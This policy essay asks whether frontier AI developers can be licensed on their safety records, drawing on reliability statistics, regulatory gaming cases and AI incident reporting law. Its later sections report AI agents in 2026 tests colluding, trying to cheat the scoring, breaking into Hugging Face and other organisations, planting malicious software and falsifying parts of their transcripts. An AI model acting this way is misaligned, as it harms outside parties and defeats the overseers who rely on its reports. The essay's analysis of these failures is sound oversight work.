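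Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less over time, because the most frequent ones show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed tests of a command and control system between its 40th and 130th failures. Total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the changed program for a long time.

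*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the same version of the software. Industrial standards sometimes allow an operating record to count in a new setting, but they call for extensive evidence. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) quote an international standard that recommends a million hours of operation for its two most demanding safety levels, along with at least two years' experience and detailed documentation of even minor changes.

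A new frontier model usually differs from its predecessor by much more than a software fix. Training gives it different weights, so it may fail on requests the old model handled well. It may also be able to cause harms the old one couldn't. People give a more capable model harder tasks and more access to their computers, so it operates under different conditions from those in which the developer built its record.

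### How much of an old record to keep

A developer usually has some reason to think its new system is at least as safe as the old one, so ignoring the old system's record would waste useful evidence. Much recent work tries to give that record partial weight using Bayesian statistics, which starts with a belief about how safe a system is and revises it as evidence arrives.

The starting belief is hard to choose. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao and colleagues applied a method called conservative Bayesian inference to RAND's problem. An assessor states only what they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The method then finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that statement and the test results. An assessor with good reasons for high confidence needs fewer miles than RAND calculated, but those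 reasons must be based on evidence other than the miles driven.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to replacements. Suppose an old system is known to fail on 1 demand in 10,000, and an assessor is 90% confident that its replacement is no worse. That leaves a 10% chance that the replacement is worse, and in the worst case it would then fail on every demand. Its expected failure rate would therefore be about 10%, and the old system's excellent record would make almost no difference to that figure.

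With the same method, 100 failure-free trials of the new system would cut that worst case from 10% to about 0.05%. Someone with no old system for comparison, using a standard assumption of ignorance, would expect a failure rate of about 1% after the same 100 trials. The old record is therefore valuable when combined with new tests, provided that the 90% confidence is justified.

Littlewood and colleagues show that, even when a new system is certain to be better than the old one, using the old system's estimate as the starting point for the new one gives results that are too optimistic once test evidence is included. Tests would quickly expose a terrible system, but a mediocre one might pass. So if the new system might be mediocre where the old one might have been terrible, more doubt can remain after the new system passes its tests.

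*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a car's record in one season adds to confidence in its safety in another, if the car itself stays the same. In one example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer driving in a city is no more dangerous than winter driving, and the car has already completed 200 driving situations in summer without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free situations from winter raises the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 from 84% to about 90%. About 120 more failure-free situations in summer would have raised it by the same amount.

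Each winter situation therefore counts for roughly an eighth as much as a summer one, and beyond some point more winter driving adds almost nothing. These numbers depend on the assumed beliefs and don't transfer to AI models. The paper also leaves software updates to future work, so the case it covers is easier than that of a new AI model. It would be hard to justify 90% confidence that a new model with new abilities is no more dangerous than the last one.

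### What the developer keeps

Many of the people and procedures behind a company's models stay the same from one model to the next, so an assessor can treat each product as a trial of the company's methods. If all n products so far have succeeded, and the assessor started with no other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 3/4 after two successes and 95% after 18.

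They thought this calculation was probably optimistic because it assumes that the products are similar, and nobody has a good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Following recommended development practices doesn't show that a system is safe either. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after about 20 years and still found little hard evidence that these practices make software more reliable. Engineers weren't even recording how often "proved" properties of programs later turned out to be false.

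Some parts of a developer's record should carry over to its next model better than others. A company that has kept intruders away from its weights for years will probably protect the next model's weights with the same defences. Its systems for noticing misuse, its speed in withdrawing a faulty model and its honesty with regulators also depend more on the company than on the model. But how well a model resists manipulation, or whether it has learned to deceive people, depends much more on that model's training, so the regulator would have to test each new model for these.

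Another advantage of company-level measures is that they yield data quickly. If a developer received 300 safety reports in two years and fixed 290 of the problems within a week, a regulator could estimate its rate of prompt fixes at 97%, give or take about two percentage points. The developer might make only four releases in the same two years. Staff leave and companies reorganise, though, so the regulator would need recent figures. A fast response also does little good if the harm is complete before anyone notices it.

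### Two clean releases

The hypothetical three-tier licence promotes a developer after 12 months and two releases without a serious incident. The approximation 3/n doesn't work for such a small number, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 78%, so two clean releases rule out only developers whose releases cause a serious incident more than 78% of the time. Four clean releases, enough to reach the top tier, lower the limit to 53%. Getting it below 10% would take 29 clean releases, or more than 14 years at two releases a year.

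Careless developers would therefore often be promoted:

| Share of the developer's releases that cause a serious incident | Chance that two releases are clean | Chance that four are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 92% |
| 10% | 81% | 66% |
| 30% | 49% | 24% |

Suppose a regulator knows that a developer is either careful, with incidents in 2% of releases, or careless, with incidents in 30%, and at first thinks the two are equally likely. After two clean releases, the chance that the developer is careful rises to 66%, and after four it is 79%. If the first release had caused a serious incident, the chance would have dropped to 6%, and getting back to 50% would have taken about eight clean releases.

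With these numbers, one incident is much better grounds for demotion than two clean releases are for promotion. The licence's route back to the top tier also seems too easy. A developer with four clean releases, then an incident, then two more clean releases would be in the top tier again, with only a one-in-three chance of being careful. That figure assumes the developer learned nothing from the incident. If demotion made it improve, the odds would be better, and the regulator would want evidence of what had changed.

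The licence would measure exposure less crudely if it counted use instead of releases, but this would do little to show that catastrophes are unlikely. Either way, a year without a serious incident rules out only rates above about three a year at the same level of use. Under California's definition, a serious incident can be one that kills or badly injures more than 50 people, and nobody would accept a rate anywhere near three of those a year.

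A better promotion rule would rely on things a regulator can measure within a year or two, such as how often safeguards fail and how quickly the developer repairs them. It would still require tests of each new model and expand access in stages. A developer with a strong record might earn a shorter review or a faster expansion, but two years without an incident would not be enough to skip the review.

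## Can a firm improve its record without becoming safer?

A regulator could promote developers according to how rarely their safeguards fail and how quickly they fix problems. Every developer would then want to improve those figures. Making safer models is only one way to do that, and engine makers, builders and employers have found cheaper ways to improve their own records.

### When results are a good basis for rules

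*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that whether a government should regulate by results depends largely on how easily it can measure the harm or something closely correlated with it. If measuring is too hard but firms are similar and their technology is stable, the government can tell them all which equipment to use. If nobody can measure the results and firms differ or keep changing, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for making firms plan for their own risks.

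Frontier AI mostly fits that last description, because developers change their methods constantly and the worst harms are rare or hard to trace. It therefore makes sense that California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks instead of results. A track-record licence would have to measure results, which such laws don't need to do. It could still work if regulators found a proxy for safety as good as engine shutdowns are for airliners.

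Coglianese later collected cases in which measured results had misled regulators. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* is Coglianese's own summary of a 2017 article, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. It argues that the supposed superiority of performance standards is largely theoretical, and it describes four problems:

- Conflict: businesses and environmental groups sue over flexible standards too.
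- Fraud and gaming: firms can use their freedom to evade a standard that the regulator can't monitor.
- Teaching to the test: a firm can meet the letter of a standard in whatever way suits it best, even if that does little for the standard's purpose.
- Tunnel vision: a firm can reach the required goal by sacrificing another one.

American rules on medicine bottles are an example of tunnel vision. They required containers that children couldn't open, and many adults couldn't open them either. Some adults who got the bottles open left them that way, which put children at more risk of poisoning. A licence that counted only dangerous answers might have a similar effect. A developer could make its model refuse every question about viruses, and people with legitimate questions might switch to a less careful company's model.

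Coglianese argues that regulators should expect firms to exploit the flexibility of performance standards and should watch for it. He doesn't reject these standards, since other kinds of rule can also fail.

### Engines that passed the test

In the 1990s the EPA limited new diesel truck engines' emissions of nitrogen oxide, a cause of smog, and checked the engines with a 20-minute laboratory test. In 1998 the government accused seven manufacturers, which together held 95% of the American market, of programming their engines to pass the test but emit up to three times the limit on the highway. The settings that raised emissions also saved fuel.

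The companies had sold about 1.3 million of these engines, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998). The engines' excess pollution in 1998 equalled the emissions of 65 million cars. Over the life of the scheme, the excess pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths, according to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*.

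Carol Browner, then head of EPA, said diesel engine manufacturers had "programmed the engine so that it knew when it was being tested" (Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Engine Makers*). The manufacturers settled but denied polluting illegally, and they said the agency had known about their designs (Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*). An article from the Independent Institute also defends them, arguing that the engines met EPA's standards on EPA's own test. If that is right, the test was more at fault than the companies, but a regulator that trusted the results would still have been wrong about the pollution.

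EPA found the problem partly by luck. One of its engineers had invented a device that measured a vehicle's emissions on the road, and colleagues were driving trucks around Virginia with it to prepare a different regulation. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) adds that an anonymous engine maker had also sent EPA data on its competitors' engines. The early road measurements weren't accurate enough for court, so EPA had manufacturers bring in engines and ran them on slightly altered versions of the laboratory test, which gave very different results.

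Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. Its software detected the official test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The fraud involved almost 600,000 cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

Regulators hadn't selected diesels for checks because they made up less than 1% of the American car market. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the non-profit that published He and Jin's history, paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road. Both Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while the BMW met it.

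Volkswagen blamed a technical fault and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update, which didn't fix the problem. It confessed in September 2015, about 16 months after regulators saw the university's results, and only after they had refused to approve its 2016 diesels. Volkswagen would have kept a licence based on official test results in good standing for nearly seven years.

In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese calls it shocking that Volkswagen's cheating took so long to discover. EPA had learned how the trick worked 17 years earlier, from the truck case. After that case, EPA limited trucks' emissions on the road, and its *Final Rule for Control of Emissions of Air Pollution* required truck manufacturers to measure them. These requirements did not cover the cars Volkswagen was selling.

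### Houses that leaked years later

New Zealand's leaky houses show what can happen when nobody finds the harm for years. In 1991 the country replaced detailed building codes with broad objectives and let builders choose how to meet them. Many built Mediterranean-style houses with smooth cladding, untreated timber frames and no gap behind the cladding for water to drain. Rain got in and rotted the frames.

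The problem affected between 22,000 and 89,000 homes, and one estimate put the financial liability at NZ$11.3 billion (Zuccollo and Hensen, *Weathertight buildings*, 2012). A builder in the early 1990s could have put up dozens of these houses and still had a spotless record.

May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, blames New Zealand's leaky houses more on weak accountability than on performance standards. Similar cladding leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes, but officials there reacted sooner. New Zealand's law did not require inspections during construction, and it let private certifiers, many of them poorly trained, approve houses. Developers could choose between a certifier and the local council, and could also build where the council was lenient. May calls this a race to the bottom. May (2007), in *Regulatory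 regimes and accountability*, warns that gaps in accountability can lead to subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which overseers come to serve the firms they oversee.

By the time the rot appeared, many of the builders and architects had closed their companies. Each party at fault was liable for the whole loss if the others couldn't pay, so local councils had to pay most of the cost. The central government later subsidised repairs.

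Zuccollo and Hensen doubt that the reform was a failure overall. They cite a rough calculation that put its net cost at about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 values and found that a productivity gain of 1.8% a year would have offset it. Nobody has shown that the reform produced such a gain. Even if it did, the owners of rotten houses would still have needed someone to pay for repairs.

The New Zealand government now plans to make each party liable only for its own share of a defect. To protect owners whose builder is no longer around, it would require warranties on most new homes, including ten years' cover for the structure. These would add about 0.5% to the cost of building (MBIE's *Proportionate liability* (2025)). The bill passed its first reading on July 2, 2026 (the New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026)).

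An AI developer could also earn its rights before the damage appeared. A thief might copy a model's weights in 2027 and use them in 2030, after the developer had reached the top tier or gone bankrupt. A licence could require insurance that outlasts the company, as New Zealand plans to. But insurers may withdraw when the losses start. May reports that insurance for building certifiers dried up during the crisis, which put many of them out of business.

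### Keeping incidents out of the log

The simplest way to improve an injury record is to record fewer injuries. American employers keep their own logs and usually leave out injuries that need only first aid. For a 2009 report on these logs, the GAO surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers. Over a third said that employers or workers had pressed them to give less treatment than an injury needed, to keep it off the log. The GAO's review of OSHA's exemption programme that year also found sites reporting inaccurate injury rates.

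Bonuses for low injury rates could make this worse, because a worker who reports a cut hand may cost the whole team its bonus. In 2012 the GAO estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had such bonuses. But it found only two studies of whether safety incentives discouraged reporting, and neither found a link, although experts and industry officials suspected one.

AI developers have even more room for judgement about what to count. An employer can argue about whether a cut needed stitches, but both sides know there was a cut. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the developer can call it an incident, a bug or a badly written instruction. If the developer's promotion depended on its incident count, it would have a reason to choose the mildest description, and its staff might stop asking questions that could lead to a worse one.

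### Moving the risk to someone else

A company can also keep its record clean by having others do the dangerous work. BP had leased the Deepwater Horizon oil rig and was in charge of the well when the rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 men. Nine of them worked for the rig's owner, Transocean, and two for another contractor, so a count of deaths among BP's own employees would have been zero.

When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, BP and Transocean managers were visiting, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss work. That record reflected how well the crew avoided falls and crushed fingers, but it was poor evidence that they could control a high-pressure well.

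An AI developer could improve its record without becoming safer by selling its riskiest capabilities through other firms. Developers often sell access to a model to companies that build products on it. If one of those products hurts somebody, the incident may appear on that company's record, or on nobody's. The developer could also write a contract that makes the customer responsible for safeguards, much as New Zealand's law left buyers to look after themselves. A licensing authority should therefore trace each incident to the model involved and count it against the developer if the model contributed, whoever ran the product.

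### Performing for the test

An AI developer could copy Volkswagen by submitting an especially cautious version of its model for testing and releasing a different one. A regulator could prevent this fairly easily by testing the version that customers use.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that language models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. Good test results may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use, even if its developer is honest.

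Volkswagen's engineers knew that their software cheated on emissions tests, but an AI developer might sincerely report an excellent result that its model wouldn't repeat outside the test. Penalties for lying wouldn't prevent this. A regulator would need evidence from real use to support the test results before relying on them to promote a developer.

### Spending a good reputation

A firm might also be careful only until it has earned wider rights. Klein and Leffler argued in 1981 that a firm keeps its promises about quality if its future profits from being trusted are worth more than what it could gain now by cheating.

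Suppose careful testing costs a top-tier developer $60 million a year. If it skips the testing, it has a 25% chance of being caught that year and losing rights worth $400 million in future profits. The average loss is 0.25 × $400 million = $100 million, which is more than the $60 million saved, so the developer does the testing.

If the rights are worth only $200 million, the average loss falls to $50 million and skipping the testing pays. The value might fall because the company is running out of money, plans to sell the business or expects Congress to repeal the licence. Even with rights worth $400 million, skipping the testing would pay if it let the company beat a rival to a product worth an extra $50 million. A company that believed its next model would determine who won the race might care very little about its standing afterwards.

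Sellers on eBay seem to behave this way. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that sellers received negative feedback at a higher rate just before they left the site than over their whole time on it. Some may have stopped trying because they were leaving, though others may have left because business was already going badly.

A long record can also protect a firm from the consequences of an incident. The regulator in the earlier calculation thinks a developer is either careful, with serious incidents in 2% of releases, or careless, with serious incidents in 30%.

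| Clean releases so far | Chance the developer is careful | After one incident | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79% | 20% | 2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 98% | 79% |

After 20 clean releases, a developer could have two serious incidents in a row and still look as safe as one with four clean releases and no incidents. The arithmetic is right if developers never become more or less careful, but a developer that knows the regulator reasons this way can become less careful and rely on its past record to offset new incidents. The hypothetical three-tier licence avoids this problem because it demotes a company after any serious incident, however long its clean record.

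### Checks that a firm can't prepare for

Unannounced checks make it harder for a firm to behave well only when it is being tested. Each year the EPA tests about 150 two- and three-year-old cars, chosen at random and borrowed from owners near its Michigan laboratory. Such testing is a strong deterrent, according to He and Jin. But random selection helps only with the vehicles in the pool, and for years the pool didn't include Volkswagen's diesels.

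Regulators also need to vary the test conditions. Toyota's on-board computers had passed a laboratory test of whether they could detect fuel vapour leaks, as California law required. In 1997 state officials punched a tiny hole in the vapour systems of a few state employees' Toyotas and drove the cars normally. The computers did not detect the leaks. Toyota later settled a case covering 2.2 million vehicles. An AI regulator could similarly open ordinary customer accounts and use a model for everyday work, without telling the developer which accounts were its own.

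Outside data helps only if the people collecting it don't depend on the firm. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that these auditors found 7% of plants above the limit for particulates, while independent rechecks found 59%. In the paper's experiment, some plants got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to rechecks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

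This is some of the best evidence for any countermeasure, because it comes from a randomised trial and shows an effect on the harm as well as on the reports. It also suggests that the independent audits now entering AI law will be much more useful if developers can't choose their auditors.

Insiders can reveal things that no test would find. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care and 14% elsewhere. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap suggests that rewards encourage people to come forward. An AI researcher who gives up valuable company shares by speaking out might need a reward as well as protection from dismissal.

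### Why punished incidents go unreported

If a regulator demotes a developer for each incident it reports, hiding an incident can cost the developer less than reporting it. Suppose demotion would cost a company $100 million and a hidden incident has a 25% chance of being discovered. If discovery leads only to the same demotion, hiding the incident costs $25 million on average, while reporting it costs $100 million.

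Reporting an incident would be cheaper than hiding it only if the total penalty for hiding it exceeded $400 million. If checks and whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 50%, that threshold would fall to $200 million. Better detection can therefore substitute for heavier penalties, and vice versa. The Mercatus Center also advises agencies to consider large penalties where fraud is likely or would be costly.

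Penalties have often been too small to deter firms from hiding problems. Companies that sell cars in the United States must tell the EPA within 15 working days when they find an emissions defect in 25 or more vehicles. In 2006 Mercedes-Benz and its parent paid $1.2 million for failing to report three such defects promptly, but the resulting recalls and extended warranties cost an estimated $59 million. The 1998 truck settlement included civil penalties of $83.4 million, or about $64 an engine.

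Cummins, one of the seven companies in that settlement, agreed in 2024 to pay $1.675 billion over claims that it had put test-cheating software in more than 630,000 pickup trucks from the 2013 to 2019 model years. The penalty, about $2,700 a truck, was the largest ever in a Clean Air Act case, according to the Department of Justice's *United States and California Announce Diesel Engine Manufacturer Cummins Inc. Agrees to…*. EPA found the software with the non-standard tests it had introduced after the Volkswagen scandal.

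However, very heavy penalties would give a company that has already hidden an incident even more reason to keep hiding it. A regulator could reduce that problem by offering a lighter penalty to companies that confess before anyone else finds out.

Aviation deals with the fear of reporting by keeping many reports away from the regulator. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached other airlines.

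The FAA set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Because pilots might not confess to the agency that could take away their licences, NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details, then shares what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA hasn't found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

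An AI version of aviation's confidential reporting system could let engineers report near misses to a body with no power over licences. These reports would be harder to keep confidential than those from aviation's thousands of pilots, because only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. A detailed account of an agent escaping its controls might identify the developer even if it didn't name the company.

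The near-miss reports would also be no use for deciding which developers to promote. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how often something happens, since a rise may only mean that more people are reporting. If the licensing authority counted the reports against developers, engineers would have the same reason to keep quiet that pilots had before 1976. The authority would have to base promotions on compulsory reports of serious incidents, checked against its own tests and outsiders' data, and leave near misses to the confidential scheme.

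## What safety record do frontier AI developers have, and who keeps it?

A regulator that tried to grade the leading AI developers in December 2026 would find many incidents but very little official information about them. Most of what outsiders know comes from accounts the companies chose to publish.

### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require frontier developers to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law will do so from January. Some of the details of the EU requirement are in a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

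| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer must report | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" | Largely the same as in California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who gets the report | The European Commission's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

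An incident report under California's SB 53 can be very short. The developer must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The state can't demand a follow-up report under the law. Large developers also send the state quarterly summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that assesses less has less to report.

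Nobody outside government can count the incident reports. California will publish only an annual summary that doesn't name the developers, and the first is due on January 1, 2027. In the EU, OpenAI is known to have reported one incident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

### Did the law cover the Hugging Face break-in?

On July 8, OpenAI began testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and looked for ways to cheat, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

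OpenAI told the AI Office, but LawAI argues that it may not have had to. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, yet it defines such incidents only for AI "systems", meaning products built for some use. Legislators added the rules on models later and never adapted the definition. An incident is serious if it leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
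- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Only harm to property could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face incident, and "property" in this part of the law seems to mean physical objects. The agents broke into computers without physically damaging them, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

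The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines cover serious cybersecurity breaches. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires a report if a model directly or indirectly leads to such a breach. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because the duty is meant to inform regulators of dangers they can't see, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

It is also unclear whether the Act covered the models. OpenAI said the internal model mainly responsible was never meant for release, and the Act mostly applies to models on the EU market. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on July 9, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident within the Act. The Act also exempts "research, testing and development" before a product is on the market, but not real-world testing. According to MLex (2026), lawmakers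 and legal experts are debating how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems.

OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It hasn't said whether it reported a June break-in at an Australian government health portal. Two developers with identical incidents could therefore file different numbers of reports because their lawyers read the definition of a reportable incident differently.

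California's definition fits the Hugging Face incident even less well. Most of its categories require death, injury or enormous damage. The category for deception by a model might apply, since some agents falsified small parts of their own transcripts. But LawAI says no developer can judge with confidence whether such behaviour raises catastrophic risk enough to count. It is also unclear from public data whether OpenAI trained its internal model with enough computing power for SB 53 to cover it.

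A licensing authority that relied on the current definition could give OpenAI a clean record for July 2026. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a better definition. LawAI suggests listing observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not harm follows. It would also apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, however much computing power it used to train them, and let the state investigate. These changes would give a licensing authority much of what it needs.

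The federal government may introduce incident reporting. In October, a new body called the Super Intelligence Force asked Pentagon official Emil Michael to set it up, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which described three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic urged other developers to check their own records.

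Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work to find those three cases. In August, it found a fourth case, from January, among transcripts the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe.

The same outside partner had built all four tests. In each, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude seemed to have believed the real targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the case that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious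 software in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges another incident, which Anthropic didn't find itself. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's testing. In that case, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

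Google later revealed that its Gemini models had hacked three companies during tests in May. Meta confirmed that one of its models had also hacked a company during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).

These disclosures have had legal consequences. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. A New Jersey bill would let the state's attorney general seek damages and large penalties whenever a developer's AI does something criminal.

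A lawsuit is only an allegation, so it would be unfair to demote a developer because someone had sued it. But the case could make the safety record more complete, since a court can order a company to hand over documents that SB 53 doesn't require it to send to anyone.

### Who checks the companies' accounts

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote the best outside account of any of these incidents. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

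OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. The dates excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in at OpenAI itself. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They write that, apart from the removals they point out in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions, and that they stand by their findings.

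The investigators also admit that, while drafting the report, they considered whether harsh treatment would stop companies from inviting them in future. This admission is a good reason to trust their candour and to want a regulator that can investigate without an invitation. METR has since called for much deeper access, which The Decoder reports would include running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

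METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents. Its agreement initially runs for eight weeks and lets it look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with METR.

Public databases depend on what companies and the press have already revealed. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor. Its entry on Anthropic, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is an AI-written summary of the three cases disclosed in July. Such a monitor is useful for finding cases, but it can't show what a company kept secret.

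### Is four worse than none?

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in its own tests, and some developers have disclosed none. This difference is weak evidence that Anthropic's models are more dangerous, because the number of incidents a company discloses depends on how hard it looks for them.

Suppose two developers have each had four incidents. One searches thoroughly and has a 90% chance of finding each incident, while the other barely looks and has a 10% chance. The first will probably report three or four. The second has a 66% chance of reporting none, since 0.9^4 = 0.66. With eight incidents, it would still have a 43% chance of reporting none. A regulator that granted licences by comparing reported incidents would usually favour the developer that barely looked.

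The total also depends on what counts as one incident. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs of its tests, each with a single agent. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was one incident with about 700 agents. Anthropic's record is four times as bad as OpenAI's if a regulator counts incidents, but OpenAI's is a hundred times as bad if the regulator counts agents. Google's disclosure could be one incident or three, depending on whether the regulator counts announcements or victims.

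A regulator could make the numbers more comparable by requiring every developer to run the same kind of search and state how many transcripts it covered. A company that found nothing in 481 million transcripts would then have a much better record than one that found nothing because it hadn't searched. An independent reviewer would have to check the search, since Anthropic's first one missed a case and Claude did much of the reviewing in the second.

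Even a thorough search can find incidents too late. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months after it happened. A regulator relying on public information in June 2026 would not have known about any of these break-ins, although several had already happened. Under the invented licence, a developer due for promotion that month would have moved up a tier.

Smaller failures are far more common than break-ins. According to an Axios report cited by LawAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did something that evaluators would consider a problem. If the companies agreed on definitions and published the number of cases alongside the amount of work their agents had done, a regulator could at least compare failure rates.

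### Should a failed test count against a developer?

All the break-ins in Anthropic's disclosures happened during testing, as did the attack on Hugging Face. Developers run such tests to find out the worst a model can do, so they switch off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. The EU's code of practice calls for tests of a model's full abilities. If every bad result counted against a developer's rights, the simplest response would be to run easier tests.

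Anthropic also argues that its models would be unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to carry out a cyberattack. It found that one set of its product safeguards would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied most closely, and another would have blocked two. This is some evidence that customers faced less risk than the test results suggest, although it comes from Anthropic itself.

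But the organisations that the models broke into hadn't agreed to take part in a test, and a break-in harms them whether or not the model has been released. These failures also show how well a company isolates dangerous experiments and how soon it notices when the isolation fails, both of which tend to carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic's January incident, for example, went unnoticed until August.

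The fairest rule would probably count an incident against a developer only if it affected someone outside the company. A model escaping and breaking into another company should count, but developers should be able to report a failed escape without penalty, since it gives them useful information. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) makes a similar distinction between an "AI incident", which causes harm, and an "AI hazard", which could cause harm.

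The penalty should match the type of failure. A developer that can't contain its experiments might lose the right to run tests without safeguards until an outsider has checked its isolation. Barring it from releasing a spelling assistant would do little for safety. If a model behaved badly, that should affect the review of that model and its successors. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A simulation may not predict real behaviour, but these figures are more useful than a count of four incidents for deciding whether to approve the newer models.

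### What the scorecards measure

Some independent groups already grade developers. The best-known grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. Seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Here are the overall grades, with two of the six areas that the panel graded:

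| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
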